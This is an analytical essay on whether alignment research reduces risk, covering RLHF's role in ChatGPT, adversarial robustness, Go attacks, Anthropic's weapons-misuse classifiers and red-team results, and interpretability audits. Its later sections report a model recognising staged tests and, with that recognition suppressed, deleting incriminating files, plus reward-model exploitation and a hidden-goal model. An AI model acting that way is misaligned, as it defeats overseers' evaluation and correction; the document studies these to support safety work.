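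Human feedback is central to what the field calls alignment. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. Its sample comes from papers that cite four influential works, including the original 2017 paper on human feedback and OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which applied the method to GPT-3. It also quotes a critic's complaint that commercial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise".

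Ngo makes that case in detail in *What just happened?* (2026). Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, and admits to having trusted OpenAI's leaders too much. In this account, Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike each made a proposal around 2018 for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check unaided. They justified work on human feedback as a first step, beginning with simple behaviours in toy environments and moving on to language models. Meanwhile Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, led the scaling of GPT-2 and GPT-3, partly on the grounds that alignment research needed stronger models.

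WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI project that let a language model browse the internet, attracted several researchers who cared about alignment. As Ngo remembers it, the argument was that models would be more honest if they could look things up. This confuses honesty, which means saying what you believe, with accuracy, which a search engine can improve. The TruthfulQA benchmark has the same problem, since its scores mostly follow capability. Someone who was then on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team replied to Ngo that they had argued against this theory of impact for WebGPT at the time.

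As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, along with techniques from InstructGPT. A researcher on the team described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 drew many billions of dollars into AI. Ngo expects that the team justified the launch by saying that someone else would do it if they didn't. But the most likely alternatives were DeepMind and Anthropic, where people who also cared about alignment were building similar chatbots. If each group treats the others' work as inevitable, all of them can conclude that their own contribution makes no difference, even though their combined effect is large.

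Christiano has defended the work on human feedback in a retrospective. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good dialogues instead. Ngo, who quotes parts of the retrospective, finds this very suspect and endorses a reply to Christiano by Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. Their factual disagreement is over how much human feedback added to what supervised learning could have achieved.

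Ngo's main evidence is OpenAI's report that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. This counts against Christiano only if the larger model had already received supervised training, as Ngo says it had. If it was plain GPT-3, the comparison shows that some further training helped a great deal, but not that human feedback was much better than imitation. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, pointed out that the smaller model had been trained to please the same kind of people who judged it, and Ngo conceded that this could greatly reduce its advantage. Ngo also quotes DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, as saying that a real chatbot needed human feedback. Hassabis is well informed, but he was describing DeepMind's own model, Sparrow.

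Christiano also defends work on human feedback by arguing that, without it, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they noticed. Researchers call the potential that builds up unused in the meantime an overhang. Ngo answers that work done earlier usually lets people do more later, and that safety researchers have found overhang arguments for speeding up almost every input to AI. But one commenter noted that the argument is about how fast AI improves once it is close to dangerous, whenever that happens. If AI reaches that stage earlier, there will be fewer chips in the world, so progress through it should be slower. This depends on how much chips will limit progress at that stage, and on how much of the investment in chips ChatGPT itself caused. The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, who defends Christiano's choice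 to work on human feedback, thinks the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked in retrospect.

The safety benefits are harder still to assess. Ngo says that the more advanced oversight methods that human feedback was supposed to lead to have mostly not arrived. The Anthropic researcher replies that nobody could tell whether a more complex method worked without first studying the simple one. The researcher also says that today's models could have been much worse, since they mostly don't cause havoc and do much of their reasoning in text that people can read. Ngo attributes most of this to luck. But he moved a little towards thinking that the work had been a reasonable bet at the time when he learned that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's most pessimistic thinkers, had praised an early paper that used human feedback to train models to summarise text. Yudkowsky had praised it because it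 measured how the method broke down under too much optimisation.

There is good evidence that people who cared about alignment, and methods they developed, helped produce ChatGPT. Their counterfactual impact on capability depends on how much longer a similar product would have taken without them, and the evidence on that is much weaker. Ngo's criticism is that a community which set out to advance alignment faster than capability did the reverse, partly because of motivated reasoning inside the companies. He doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world.

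Ngo concludes from this that the line between alignment research and capability research has lost most of its meaning, and prefers to back work that aims at deep scientific understanding. The Anthropic researcher agrees that the distinction is poor, but thinks alignment progress will almost inevitably make AI more commercially useful, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. *Safetywashing* had measured the same confusion in benchmarks, as one of its authors pointed out in the discussion, but it proposes to draw the line better by measuring it.

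Measuring how safety benchmarks correlate with capability would not catch everything that worries Ngo. The correlation shows whether more capable models do better on a safety test, but not whether a safety method makes models more capable or easier to sell. A defence against jailbreaks could do well on a benchmark with no link to capability and still persuade a bank to buy the model, and the bank's money would help pay for a more capable one.

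## When robustness research reduces risk

Unlike defences against jailbreaks, much of the robustness research of the 2010s did not protect a product that people use. Researchers trained image classifiers to withstand tiny changes to photographs, and often described the result as a gain in safety or security. This work is a good test of Rogers-Smith's warning about "random robustness" research because it has gone on for more than ten years and some of the researchers have since judged what it achieved.

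Robustness became a safety topic partly through *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. One of the paper's five problems was how to keep a system reliable when its inputs differ from its training data. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) notes that the 2016 paper emphasised accidents in machine-learning systems. A 2021 research agenda put robustness first among four safety problems and listed alignment separately. According to a Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary, the agenda used "robustness" to mean reliability "in the face of adversaries and highly unusual situations".

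Most experiments covered a much narrower problem. They grew out of a 2013 discovery that a change too small for people to notice could make an image classifier give the wrong answer.

### The standard experiment

A typical study looked for the worst small change to each image, trained the classifier on the changed images, and reported how often it still gave the right answer. The usual formula for this adversarial training is:

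min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

- x is an image, and y is its correct label, such as "cat".
- δ is the change, which adds or subtracts a little from each colour value in the image.
- ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. In the commonest version, this is the largest change to any single colour value.
- ε is the size limit.
- θ stands for the classifier's internal settings, which training adjusts.
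- L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the classifier's answer is.
- E is the average over all the images and their labels.

The maximum inside the brackets is the loss under the most damaging change within the limit. Training then adjusts the settings to minimise the average of this worst-case loss.

CIFAR-10, a common test set, consists of small photographs in ten classes, each made up of 3,072 colour values. The limit is 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so all the values may change, each by up to 8. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every allowed change. Researchers can't try every change, so they run several strong attacks and count the images the classifier still gets right. The true figure may be lower, because a better attack might succeed. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and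 Ganguli, 2026) describes a standard network that gets 94.78% of unaltered images right and has a robust accuracy of 0%.

### The search for a real threat

The best-known criticism of this setting came from inside the field. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found that well over fifty papers followed roughly the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make changes that nobody could notice, and found no compelling example. Spammers, for example, write their messages from scratch. People who illegally stream a boxing match can alter the picture noticeably, as long as viewers can still follow the fight.

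Papers often justified the setting with the example of a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car. But someone who wanted to cause a crash would have cruder and more reliable options, and signs also blow over in the wind, so designers have to make the car safe even when it detects no sign. Many defences also reduced accuracy on ordinary images. This could make a system less secure, because an attacker who may submit any image can use one that the classifier gets wrong.

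Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, had helped to establish the small-change setting. He and his earlier co-authors intended it as a toy problem that was easy to score, and hoped that a solution would carry over to harder problems. By 2018, the best methods essentially trained for the score, and their gains did not seem to carry over to other kinds of attack. Goodfellow still thought research on small changes could be useful basic science if it revealed something fundamental about neural networks.

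Companies weren't waiting to use the results either. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations knew about such attacks but had no tools to deal with them. The survey also quotes the remark "This looks futuristic".

### What a decade of work achieved

In the 2024 talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many published defences, told alignment researchers that the field had produced over nine thousand papers in ten years and made very limited progress on one small problem. Robustness scores on CIFAR-10 had seemed to rise steadily until 2020, but had since levelled off. Carlini advised the audience to choose problems they could solve without also having to solve this one.

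Carlini and Florian Tramèr, another leading researcher in the area, went further in a paper with two colleagues. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that the move to language models has made things worse, and that another decade of work may fail to produce meaningful progress. They give three main reasons:

- **The goal is vague.** A cat labelled as guacamole is plainly an error. Whether an answer is harmful is a matter of judgement, and researchers often leave that judgement to another language model. Many such judges count any answer other than a refusal as harmful, even if it is useless to a criminal.
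- **The attacks have no natural limit.** Any text might make a model misbehave, so there is no equivalent of ε that would let researchers compare two defences on equal terms.
- **The tests are weaker.** For image classifiers, automatic searches found the worst cases better than people did. For language models, skilled people still do better, which makes thorough testing slow and hard to repeat. Companies also update their models without saying so.

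Carlini said in the talk that he could tell within two days whether a defence for an image classifier worked, but didn't think anyone could do this for a language model. Published results support his doubt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 recent defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks.

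A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no change to the input within the size limit will alter the model's answer. This avoids the testing problem, but the guarantee may still not be relevant to real risks. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that users may expect more protection from the word "guaranteed" than they get.

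Rando and colleagues also set out several replies to their own argument. One is that the problems have become harder because researchers have moved from toy games to real security, as Gilmer and colleagues had asked them to. Another is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of average attacks, but say models have barely improved against the worst ones.

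They partly recommend going back to small, well-defined problems. This seems to contradict the 2018 criticism, but both papers say researchers should state their purpose. Research meant to improve security has to address a real threat, though a vague measure of harm may be good enough. A toy problem is fine when the purpose is scientific understanding, as long as the researchers don't claim that it protects anyone.

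Salvatore and colleagues' paper is a recent example of the scientific kind. They measured the number of independent ways in which the images in a class can vary. It was about 10 for real photographs in CIFAR-10, and about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for the images that a standard network confidently put in the same class. The images that the network classifies as cats therefore fill nearly all of the space of possible images, so any picture of a dog is very close to one of them. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had narrower classes, though even the best were far from the human figure. They call robustness a warm-up problem for alignment, since making an AI act as people intend across all possible inputs may be harder still. This path from basic science to reduced risk is plausible but long. The evidence so far consists of a correlation across networks and a simplified mathematical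 model.

### Models that supervise other models

A better argument for robustness than the one about street signs is that most plans for aligning a powerful AI use other AI models to train or check it, and those models can be fooled too. FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit, made this argument in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It calls the AI that acts in the world the main system and the models that train or check it helpers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, the helper is the reward model, which has learned people's preferences. If it mistakenly gives some bad answers high scores, training will tend to steer the main system towards those answers, even if nobody intends an attack.

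FAR.AI rated the risk of several alignment methods by how able the main system would be to exploit the helper model used to train or inspect it, and how much incentive it would have to do so. It rated learning from a reward model and most forms of scalable oversight as high risk. It rated tools that only inspect a finished model as low to medium risk, because the main system gets no direct reward for fooling them. The ratings are subjective, but they give researchers a reason to work on some models before others. FAR.AI was less worried about flaws in the main system itself, since an aligned system that someone could trick would not necessarily be dangerous.

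A reward model may not have to be robust to everything. If people keep rating new answers during training, they can correct the model's mistakes as they appear, so poor robustness mostly means paying for more ratings. FAR.AI accepts that this helps. But the main system might find new mistakes faster than people can correct them, or learn to fool the raters as well.

Reward models also avoid some of the measurement problems that Rando and colleagues describe. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) points out that a reward model fails whenever it scores a rejected text above the chosen one, which anyone can check directly. Adversarial training seems to help too. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), it made reward models more robust, and the language models trained with them exploited scoring mistakes less.

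Someone can accept that robustness matters a great deal and still conclude that another robustness paper is a poor use of their time. FAR.AI gave a 20% chance that anyone would solve robustness before AI transforms the world, and a 35% chance that nobody ever would. Thousands of researchers had already tried, with modest success, so FAR.AI was more excited about alignment methods that still work when some of the models involved are vulnerable.

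### The Go experiments

Many safety researchers had assumed that robustness would come naturally as AI became more capable. FAR.AI and its collaborators tested this on the board game Go, where the best programs are far stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) trained opponents that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, a leading program, at superhuman settings. The opponents won by leading KataGo into blunders rather than by playing Go well, and human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help.

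KataGo's developers had not designed it to resist such opponents, so a follow-up study tried to fix the weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, chose Go because it should be an easy case. The rules limit what an opponent can do, and the main weakness was one that people could explain to a beginner. They tested each defence against newly trained opponents:

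| Defence | Result against a new opponent |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developers added examples of the known weakness to its training | The opponent won 91% of games, after training with 6% as much computing power as KataGo |
| Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an opponent looked for weaknesses and KataGo learned to resist them | The opponent won 81% of games, after training with less than 5% as much computing power |
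| Tseng and colleagues built a Go program on a different type of neural network | The program still had the original weakness |

The first two defences worked well against the opponents KataGo had trained against. They failed against new opponents, which often exploited the same weakness in a slightly different way that a human would have handled easily. Giving KataGo more time to compute each move lowered both win rates in the table but did not remove the problem.

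A similar imbalance appears in small language models. *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk by Gleave (2024), describes models trained to recognise spam or harmful text. Making them about a thousand times larger made them more robust, but inefficiently and not on every task. Training them against attacks worked better, and doubling the effort put into this training doubled the effort an attacker needed. But the defender still needed orders of magnitude more effort than the attacker.

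The Go experiments have a path to impact because they tested an assumption behind many alignment plans, and the result gave researchers a reason to change those plans. A Go program's loss endangers nobody in itself, so the impact depends on how closely Go programs resemble the models that will supervise advanced AI, which nobody has established.

### A safeguard in use

The clearest recent example of robustness research that has been put to use is Anthropic's system for stopping people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the original version, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), one classifier checked what the user wrote and another checked what the model answered. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and is not allowed.

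*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a less compute-intensive replacement that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models at the time. A very simple classifier reads the model's internal activity during every conversation, which takes almost no extra compute because the model has already produced that activity. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to block the answer.

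| | Older design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Requests refused in normal use | 0.073% | 0.050% |
| Computing cost (older design = 100) | 100 | 3.5 |
| Serious failures found by testers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

A method counted as a serious failure if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The new design's refusal rate was measured over a month in which it ran in the background on real traffic. People hired to break the design found the failures, spending about 1,700 hours on the attempt.

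The evidence that the new design uses less compute is much stronger than the evidence that it is more robust. At the older design's failure rate, testers would find an average of about 3.7 serious failures in 198,000 attempts, and if failures are independent, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The questions and the testers' rewards also changed along the way. Experts working outside the main programme found methods that beat an intermediate version on a wide range of questions.

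Cost matters a lot for the path to impact, though, because a company has little reason to switch off a safeguard that costs almost nothing. The first version added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real requests, which Cunningham and colleagues say made it less practical to deploy. How much a safeguard reduces the overall risk also depends on whether someone Claude refuses can get the same help from another model.

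### Two projects side by side

Gilmer and colleagues examined the best available defence for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Despite many attempts, nobody had broken it under the rules it was designed for. They considered how it would perform in a real use, such as filtering abusive pictures out of social media, where an attacker could change a picture by any amount as long as it stayed recognisable. When they altered the digits just as freely, while keeping every one readable to people, the defence failed every time.

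| | Digit defence | Constitutional Classifiers++ |
|---|---|---|
| System it protects | None | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Threat | Any change to an image below a size limit | People seeking detailed help with weapons of mass destruction |
| User | None | Anthropic |
| Result under its own rules | Unbroken as of 2018 | One serious failure in 198,000 attempts |
| What further success would change | A score | How easily people can get such help from Claude |

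The digit defence was the more complete success as research, but it made nobody safer. Its rules didn't describe any attacker that anyone had encountered, so a better score gave nobody a reason to act differently. The tests of the Anthropic system were messier and the result was less certain, but the testers were trying to do what a real attacker would do, and the company that funded the research could use it immediately.

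Robustness research can have a path to impact without naming a system, a threat and a user. Adversarial training, the method behind the digit defence, later proved useful for reward models, a benefit that its scores on digits could not have shown. The Go experiments had no user either, but they could have come out the other way, which would have given alignment researchers less reason to worry about the models they rely on.

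## When interpretability research reduces risk

Like the small-change setting, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave many interpretability researchers a narrow problem on which they could easily measure progress. SAEs are small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features that people can try to name. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Neel Nanda runs, spent much of 2024 on SAEs. It then tested them on practical tasks, published the mostly disappointing results and moved on to other work.

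### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation, for every word or part of a word. A single number in the list rarely means anything by itself, because the model seems to represent far more concepts than the list has numbers, and so uses each number for many concepts.

An SAE tries to separate the concepts again. It turns the activation x into a much longer list f, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

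f = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

- f lists the strength of each feature. Some of Google DeepMind's SAEs had about 131,000 features.
- σ sets weak features to zero, so that only a few stay active.
- V holds one direction for each feature, and x̂ is the sum of the active directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength.
- W, V, b and c are settings that training adjusts.

Training tries to keep this sum small:

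‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term is the reconstruction error, which measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the original. The second is a penalty for using many features, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the SAE could copy the activation by using thousands of features at once, which would not help explain it.

Suppose a sentence mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. A good SAE might rebuild the activation from a strong feature for the bridge, a weaker one for San Francisco and a few dozen others. The SAE learns these features without labels, so researchers work out afterwards what each one stands for, by reading the passages that activate it most strongly or having a language model read them.

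In October 2023, Anthropic extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer language model. The following May, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) described SAEs with up to 34 million features trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a full-sized commercial model. Some of the features related to deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and security flaws in code.

Researchers hoped the features would match the concepts a model works with, so that its developers could look at any activation and see what the model was representing, including things that did not appear in its output. Amodei compared the aim of interpretability to a precise MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, and wrote in April 2025 that recent breakthroughs had given the field a real chance of success.

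### A year of better scores

Most SAE research in 2024 measured two things, the reconstruction error and the number of active features. Allowing more active features lowers the error, so a new design counted as progress if it had a lower error with the same number. The Google DeepMind team found several such designs.

The team later struggled to say what these gains were worth. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), zero error would be fantastic but is highly unrealistic, and nobody knew how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful for a given purpose. The team felt it had learned little in the six months after Anthropic's 2023 result about whether SAEs could make any activation readable. It now regards its choice of measure as a significant tactical mistake.

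Scores for readability could mislead too. Researchers usually ask a language model to explain each feature, check how well the explanation predicts when the feature is active, and average the results over all features. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, describe an extreme SAE in which most features each respond to one particular pair of words, while a much smaller number of unreadable features represent everything else. Its average score would be excellent even though its most important features were unreadable. Smith and colleagues recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often.

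### The harmful-intent test

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues reported a test that didn't depend on any of these scores. They wanted a task that people with no interest in interpretability would still care about, so they chose detecting harmful requests from chatbot users.

The standard tool for this is a linear probe, a simple classifier that adds up all the numbers in an activation with a weight for each. A linear probe can latch on to accidental patterns in its training examples. Smith and colleagues expected a probe that used only a few SAE features to make this mistake less often, and so to cope better with unfamiliar prompts. They tested this in four steps:

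1. They collected 4,046 training prompts, some harmful and some harmless. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts. They also put harmful text inside innocent tasks, such as counting the words in it.
2. They collected another 3,850 prompts from different sources, with jailbreaks and innocent tasks that did not appear in training.
3. They trained the probes on activations from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small Google model.
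4. They scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A perfect probe scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

| Probe | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activation | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One SAE feature | Much worse, even on the training prompts | Worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 SAE features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
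| Linear probe on the activation as rebuilt by the SAE | About 0.002 lower | 0.04 to 0.05 lower |

The SAE probes did worst where Smith and colleagues had expected them to have an advantage. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The last row suggests that one reason for the gap is that the SAE discards some of the information a probe needs to work on new kinds of prompt.

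Smith and colleagues considered several possible explanations for this result. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly at this task. Or it may be such a combination, but current SAEs may represent those concepts poorly or miss some of them. The first would be a basic problem with the method, while better training might fix the second. They guessed that more than one cause was at work.

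Other groups were finding much the same. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared SAE probes with simpler methods on a wide range of datasets. A post summarising the work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that SAE probes did not consistently beat the simpler methods even under difficult conditions, and suggests that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on tasks people care about. Separate studies had disappointing results when using SAEs to remove dangerous knowledge from a model (unlearning) and to steer its behaviour. Among the exceptions, one study found SAEs better at detecting personal information, although they did worse than other methods when the data was only in English.

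### What sparse autoencoders were good for

SAEs proved most useful when researchers did not know what they were looking for. While preparing the harmful-intent test, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. Their data included harmless questions, but all the harmful prompts were instructions, so a probe trained on it could have scored well by checking for question marks. The SAEs helped the researchers fix this problem before the final comparison, in which the linear probe outperformed the SAEs.

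Even this benefit may not need an SAE, since Kantamneni and colleagues used simpler methods to find similar flaws in datasets. But Google DeepMind credits SAEs and closely related tools with several discoveries about models, such as that they have internal signals for whether they know facts about a person or thing, and that they sometimes plan ahead when writing. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and SAEs helped other researchers, who had not been told the goal, to find it. The Google DeepMind team admits that the task was easier than it would be in real life, because the investigators could search the model's training data, a small part of which was obviously suspicious.

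The team concluded that SAEs are a powerful tool for exploration, but that researchers who already know what they want to study do better to build a dataset for it. It cut back its SAE work because the results did not justify the effort the field was putting in. Others have continued to work on SAEs. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them a valuable tool and describes a new variety.

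### A reasonable bet with a poor measure

Research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had a path to impact. If SAEs had made any activation readable, developers could have used them in many ways, including to check a model for bad aims before release. SAEs have fallen well short of this, so the research is a partly failed bet.

The bet on SAEs also looked reasonable at the time. In the debate *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a participant who was sceptical of the field still counted the early SAE results as good news. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the field's harshest critics, later admitted he was surprised by how well SAEs worked, because friends had tried the idea before without success.

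Reconstruction error is harder to defend as a measure of progress. A team could reduce it by another few per cent and meet its own goal without giving anyone a reason to do anything differently, except perhaps to try for a further reduction. The test on harmful prompts could have come out either way, and its result changed what the Google DeepMind team worked on. The team believes it could have made faster progress by using such tests from the start. It now ties each project to a practical task on current models, where better results should indicate progress towards a larger safety goal.

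SAEs may still reduce risk despite this result. Smith and colleagues point out that a single failure or success may only reflect the choice of task. They were more worried that SAEs, supposedly a large advance, had so few clear wins over simple methods. The results also provide little evidence about other kinds of interpretability. The linear probe that won the comparison also uses a model's internal activity, and it did so well that the team recommended probes as a way to monitor models for unsafe behaviour with little computation. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda described probes as a "really boring technique" that works.

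### The tests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised

The clearest example of interpretability with a path to impact comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Anthropic tests its models with staged scenarios that tempt them to misbehave. In one scenario from a set of 100, the model reads company emails showing that an inspection is about to uncover its own misconduct, and learns that it could delete the evidence without leaving a record. Claude Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios in this set, while Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none.

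Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in the test scenarios, but in over 80% of them it also remarked that it seemed to be in a test. This made the result less reassuring, because a model that behaves well when it recognises a test may behave differently with real users. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a long report on the model's testing, describes a two-stage investigation of this problem.

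The researchers first used an SAE to compare the finished model with a version from partway through training. On the staged scenarios, several of the features that had grown most related to fake, fictional or machine-generated content. This suggested that training had made the model more sensitive to signs of a test.

They then tried to suppress that sensitivity with steering vectors. To make one, they gave the model the sentence "The following is a fictional scenario" and recorded its activation at the end. They did the same with "The following is a real scenario" and subtracted the second activation from the first. The difference is a direction that roughly represents "fictional rather than real". While the model worked through a scenario, they pushed its activations in the opposite direction at every word. They made four vectors from pairs of prompts and took ten more from SAE features.

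| Scenarios | Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test | Misbehaviour, unaltered | Misbehaviour, with a vector suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 staged temptations | Over 80% | 0% | At most 8–9%, depending on the vector |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | A few per cent at most |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

A strong enough push in any direction might make a model behave oddly. To check this, Anthropic also suppressed ten random SAE features with equal force, and none caused misbehaviour. But the vector meant to stand for "this is a test" might also contain something related to good conduct, and Anthropic could not rule this out. Suppressing the vector may also have made the model reason less carefully. When the altered model deleted the incriminating files, it did not discuss the decision, which is unusual.

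Google DeepMind presents this as a case in which interpretability researchers restored Anthropic's ability to evaluate a leading model. That slightly overstates the evidence. Most of the steering vectors produced misbehaviour in 5% of the temptation scenarios or fewer, and some produced none. The rate also stayed at or below the older model's, so Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained only part of the improvement. Interpretability wasn't needed to notice the problem, since the model usually stated its suspicion openly. Researchers used the steering experiments to estimate how much that suspicion affected the model's behaviour.

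This was still useful to know, because Anthropic was about to release the model and a much higher figure would have given it reason to wait. More realistic tests, the obvious alternative, were hard to build, partly because the model could tell when another language model had written the text. Google DeepMind's team could not think of any method it expected to work better than steering.

The team also noted that SAEs, despite years of effort, had not beaten a vector made from two short sentences. But the system card reports some evidence in their favour. SAE features first pointed to the change during training. In a separate set of longer conversations, suppressing the feature for fake or suspicious content was one of the two changes that most broadly increased bad behaviour.

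### The case against understanding everything

In August 2023, Segerie criticised the whole field in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. The essay argued that whatever people hoped to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. It also argued that auditing a model for deception was out of reach and that too many junior researchers were choosing the area. It added that finding a feature for lying would not show that a model lies, because a model can recognise lies, and be able to tell them, without lying to anyone.

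Segerie later reviewed the essay and gave each claim a rough probability of having been right. Segerie now thought that "out of reach" was slightly too strong and that the warning about interpretability making models more capable was probably wrong, but still could not name an interpretability technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical task on a realistic model. The Sonnet 4.5 audit, which came after this review, is a good candidate for an example.

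In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) criticise a narrower goal, explaining a model's behaviour by tracing its individual parts. They doubt that anyone could compress the workings of a leading model, which takes up terabytes, into a paragraph that a person could keep in mind. If that were possible, they argue, a far smaller model should have been able to do the same job. A summary would also leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

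Hendrycks and Hiscott also list methods that caused excitement and then disappointed. One method highlighted the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision, but the highlighted parts barely changed when researchers set whole layers of the model to random values. In another case, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, but those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. They put the returns from a decade of such work at roughly zero.

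The compression argument is strong against a complete explanation of a model, but weaker against a partial one that answers a single question. Anthropic's researchers understood very little of what happened inside Sonnet 4.5 and still got a useful estimate. But Hendrycks and Hiscott could fairly cite that result as support for their own view. They recommend studying patterns across many neurons and using them to control a model, and a steering vector does this.

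### The case for understanding everything

Google DeepMind has stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks, although it wants some researchers to continue. Leo Gao of OpenAI's interpretability team replied within days with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal statement that gives two reasons to keep trying.

The first is that behaviour alone may not distinguish a scheming model from one that isn't. Gao compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives a patchy and sometimes misleading picture, whereas a proper debugger often reveals several wrong assumptions at once.

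The second concerns future systems, which may be very different from today's. Someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to predict when it will stop working. In terms of the chain set out earlier, Gao accepts a lower chance of getting results in exchange for a better chance that they will carry over to future systems.

Gao also disputes that ambitious work lacks ways to measure progress. Researchers can remove everything from a model except the parts that supposedly explain a behaviour, and check whether the behaviour survives. In 2022, a well-known explanation of one simple behaviour needed more than two dozen of a model's attention heads, each with 64 channels. OpenAI's newer method explains behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that this comparison is not quite fair, because OpenAI trained new models designed to be easy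 to understand, while the earlier researchers studied an existing one.

On the strictest tests Gao's colleagues can devise, every existing method scores zero. Gao takes this to mean that there is plenty of room to improve. It could equally mean that the goal is very far off, and Gao accepts that it may be impossible. One commenter thought it was impossible, because a model contains too much detail for any person to hold in mind, and even answering one question correctly requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns the answer. The commenter still wanted the work to continue, because it might produce new tools and was more likely to apply to very different systems.

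Another commenter made a stronger argument for ambitious interpretability research. When developers use a warning signal to change a model, they risk training it to hide the signal. Probes and steering vectors may therefore become less reliable the more people depend on them. A deeper understanding of the model might let developers correct what caused the warning instead.

### Model audits in 2026

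Interpretability has since become a more regular part of Anthropic's audits. A later Claude system card has sections on suppressing the model's awareness of tests and using internal features to investigate deception. The audit of Claude Sonnet 5 in 2026 found that the model's internal activity could largely distinguish tests from real use, although Anthropic saw only modest effects on behaviour.

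*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that translates activations into English. The researchers train two copies of a language model together. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. As with an SAE, the training goal is accurate reconstruction, but this time the researchers also tested the tool on practical problems. One of them, Kantamneni, had led the sceptical study of SAE probes.

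One case came up during the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, when early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user's first language as Russian, even before anything in the conversation hinted at it. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

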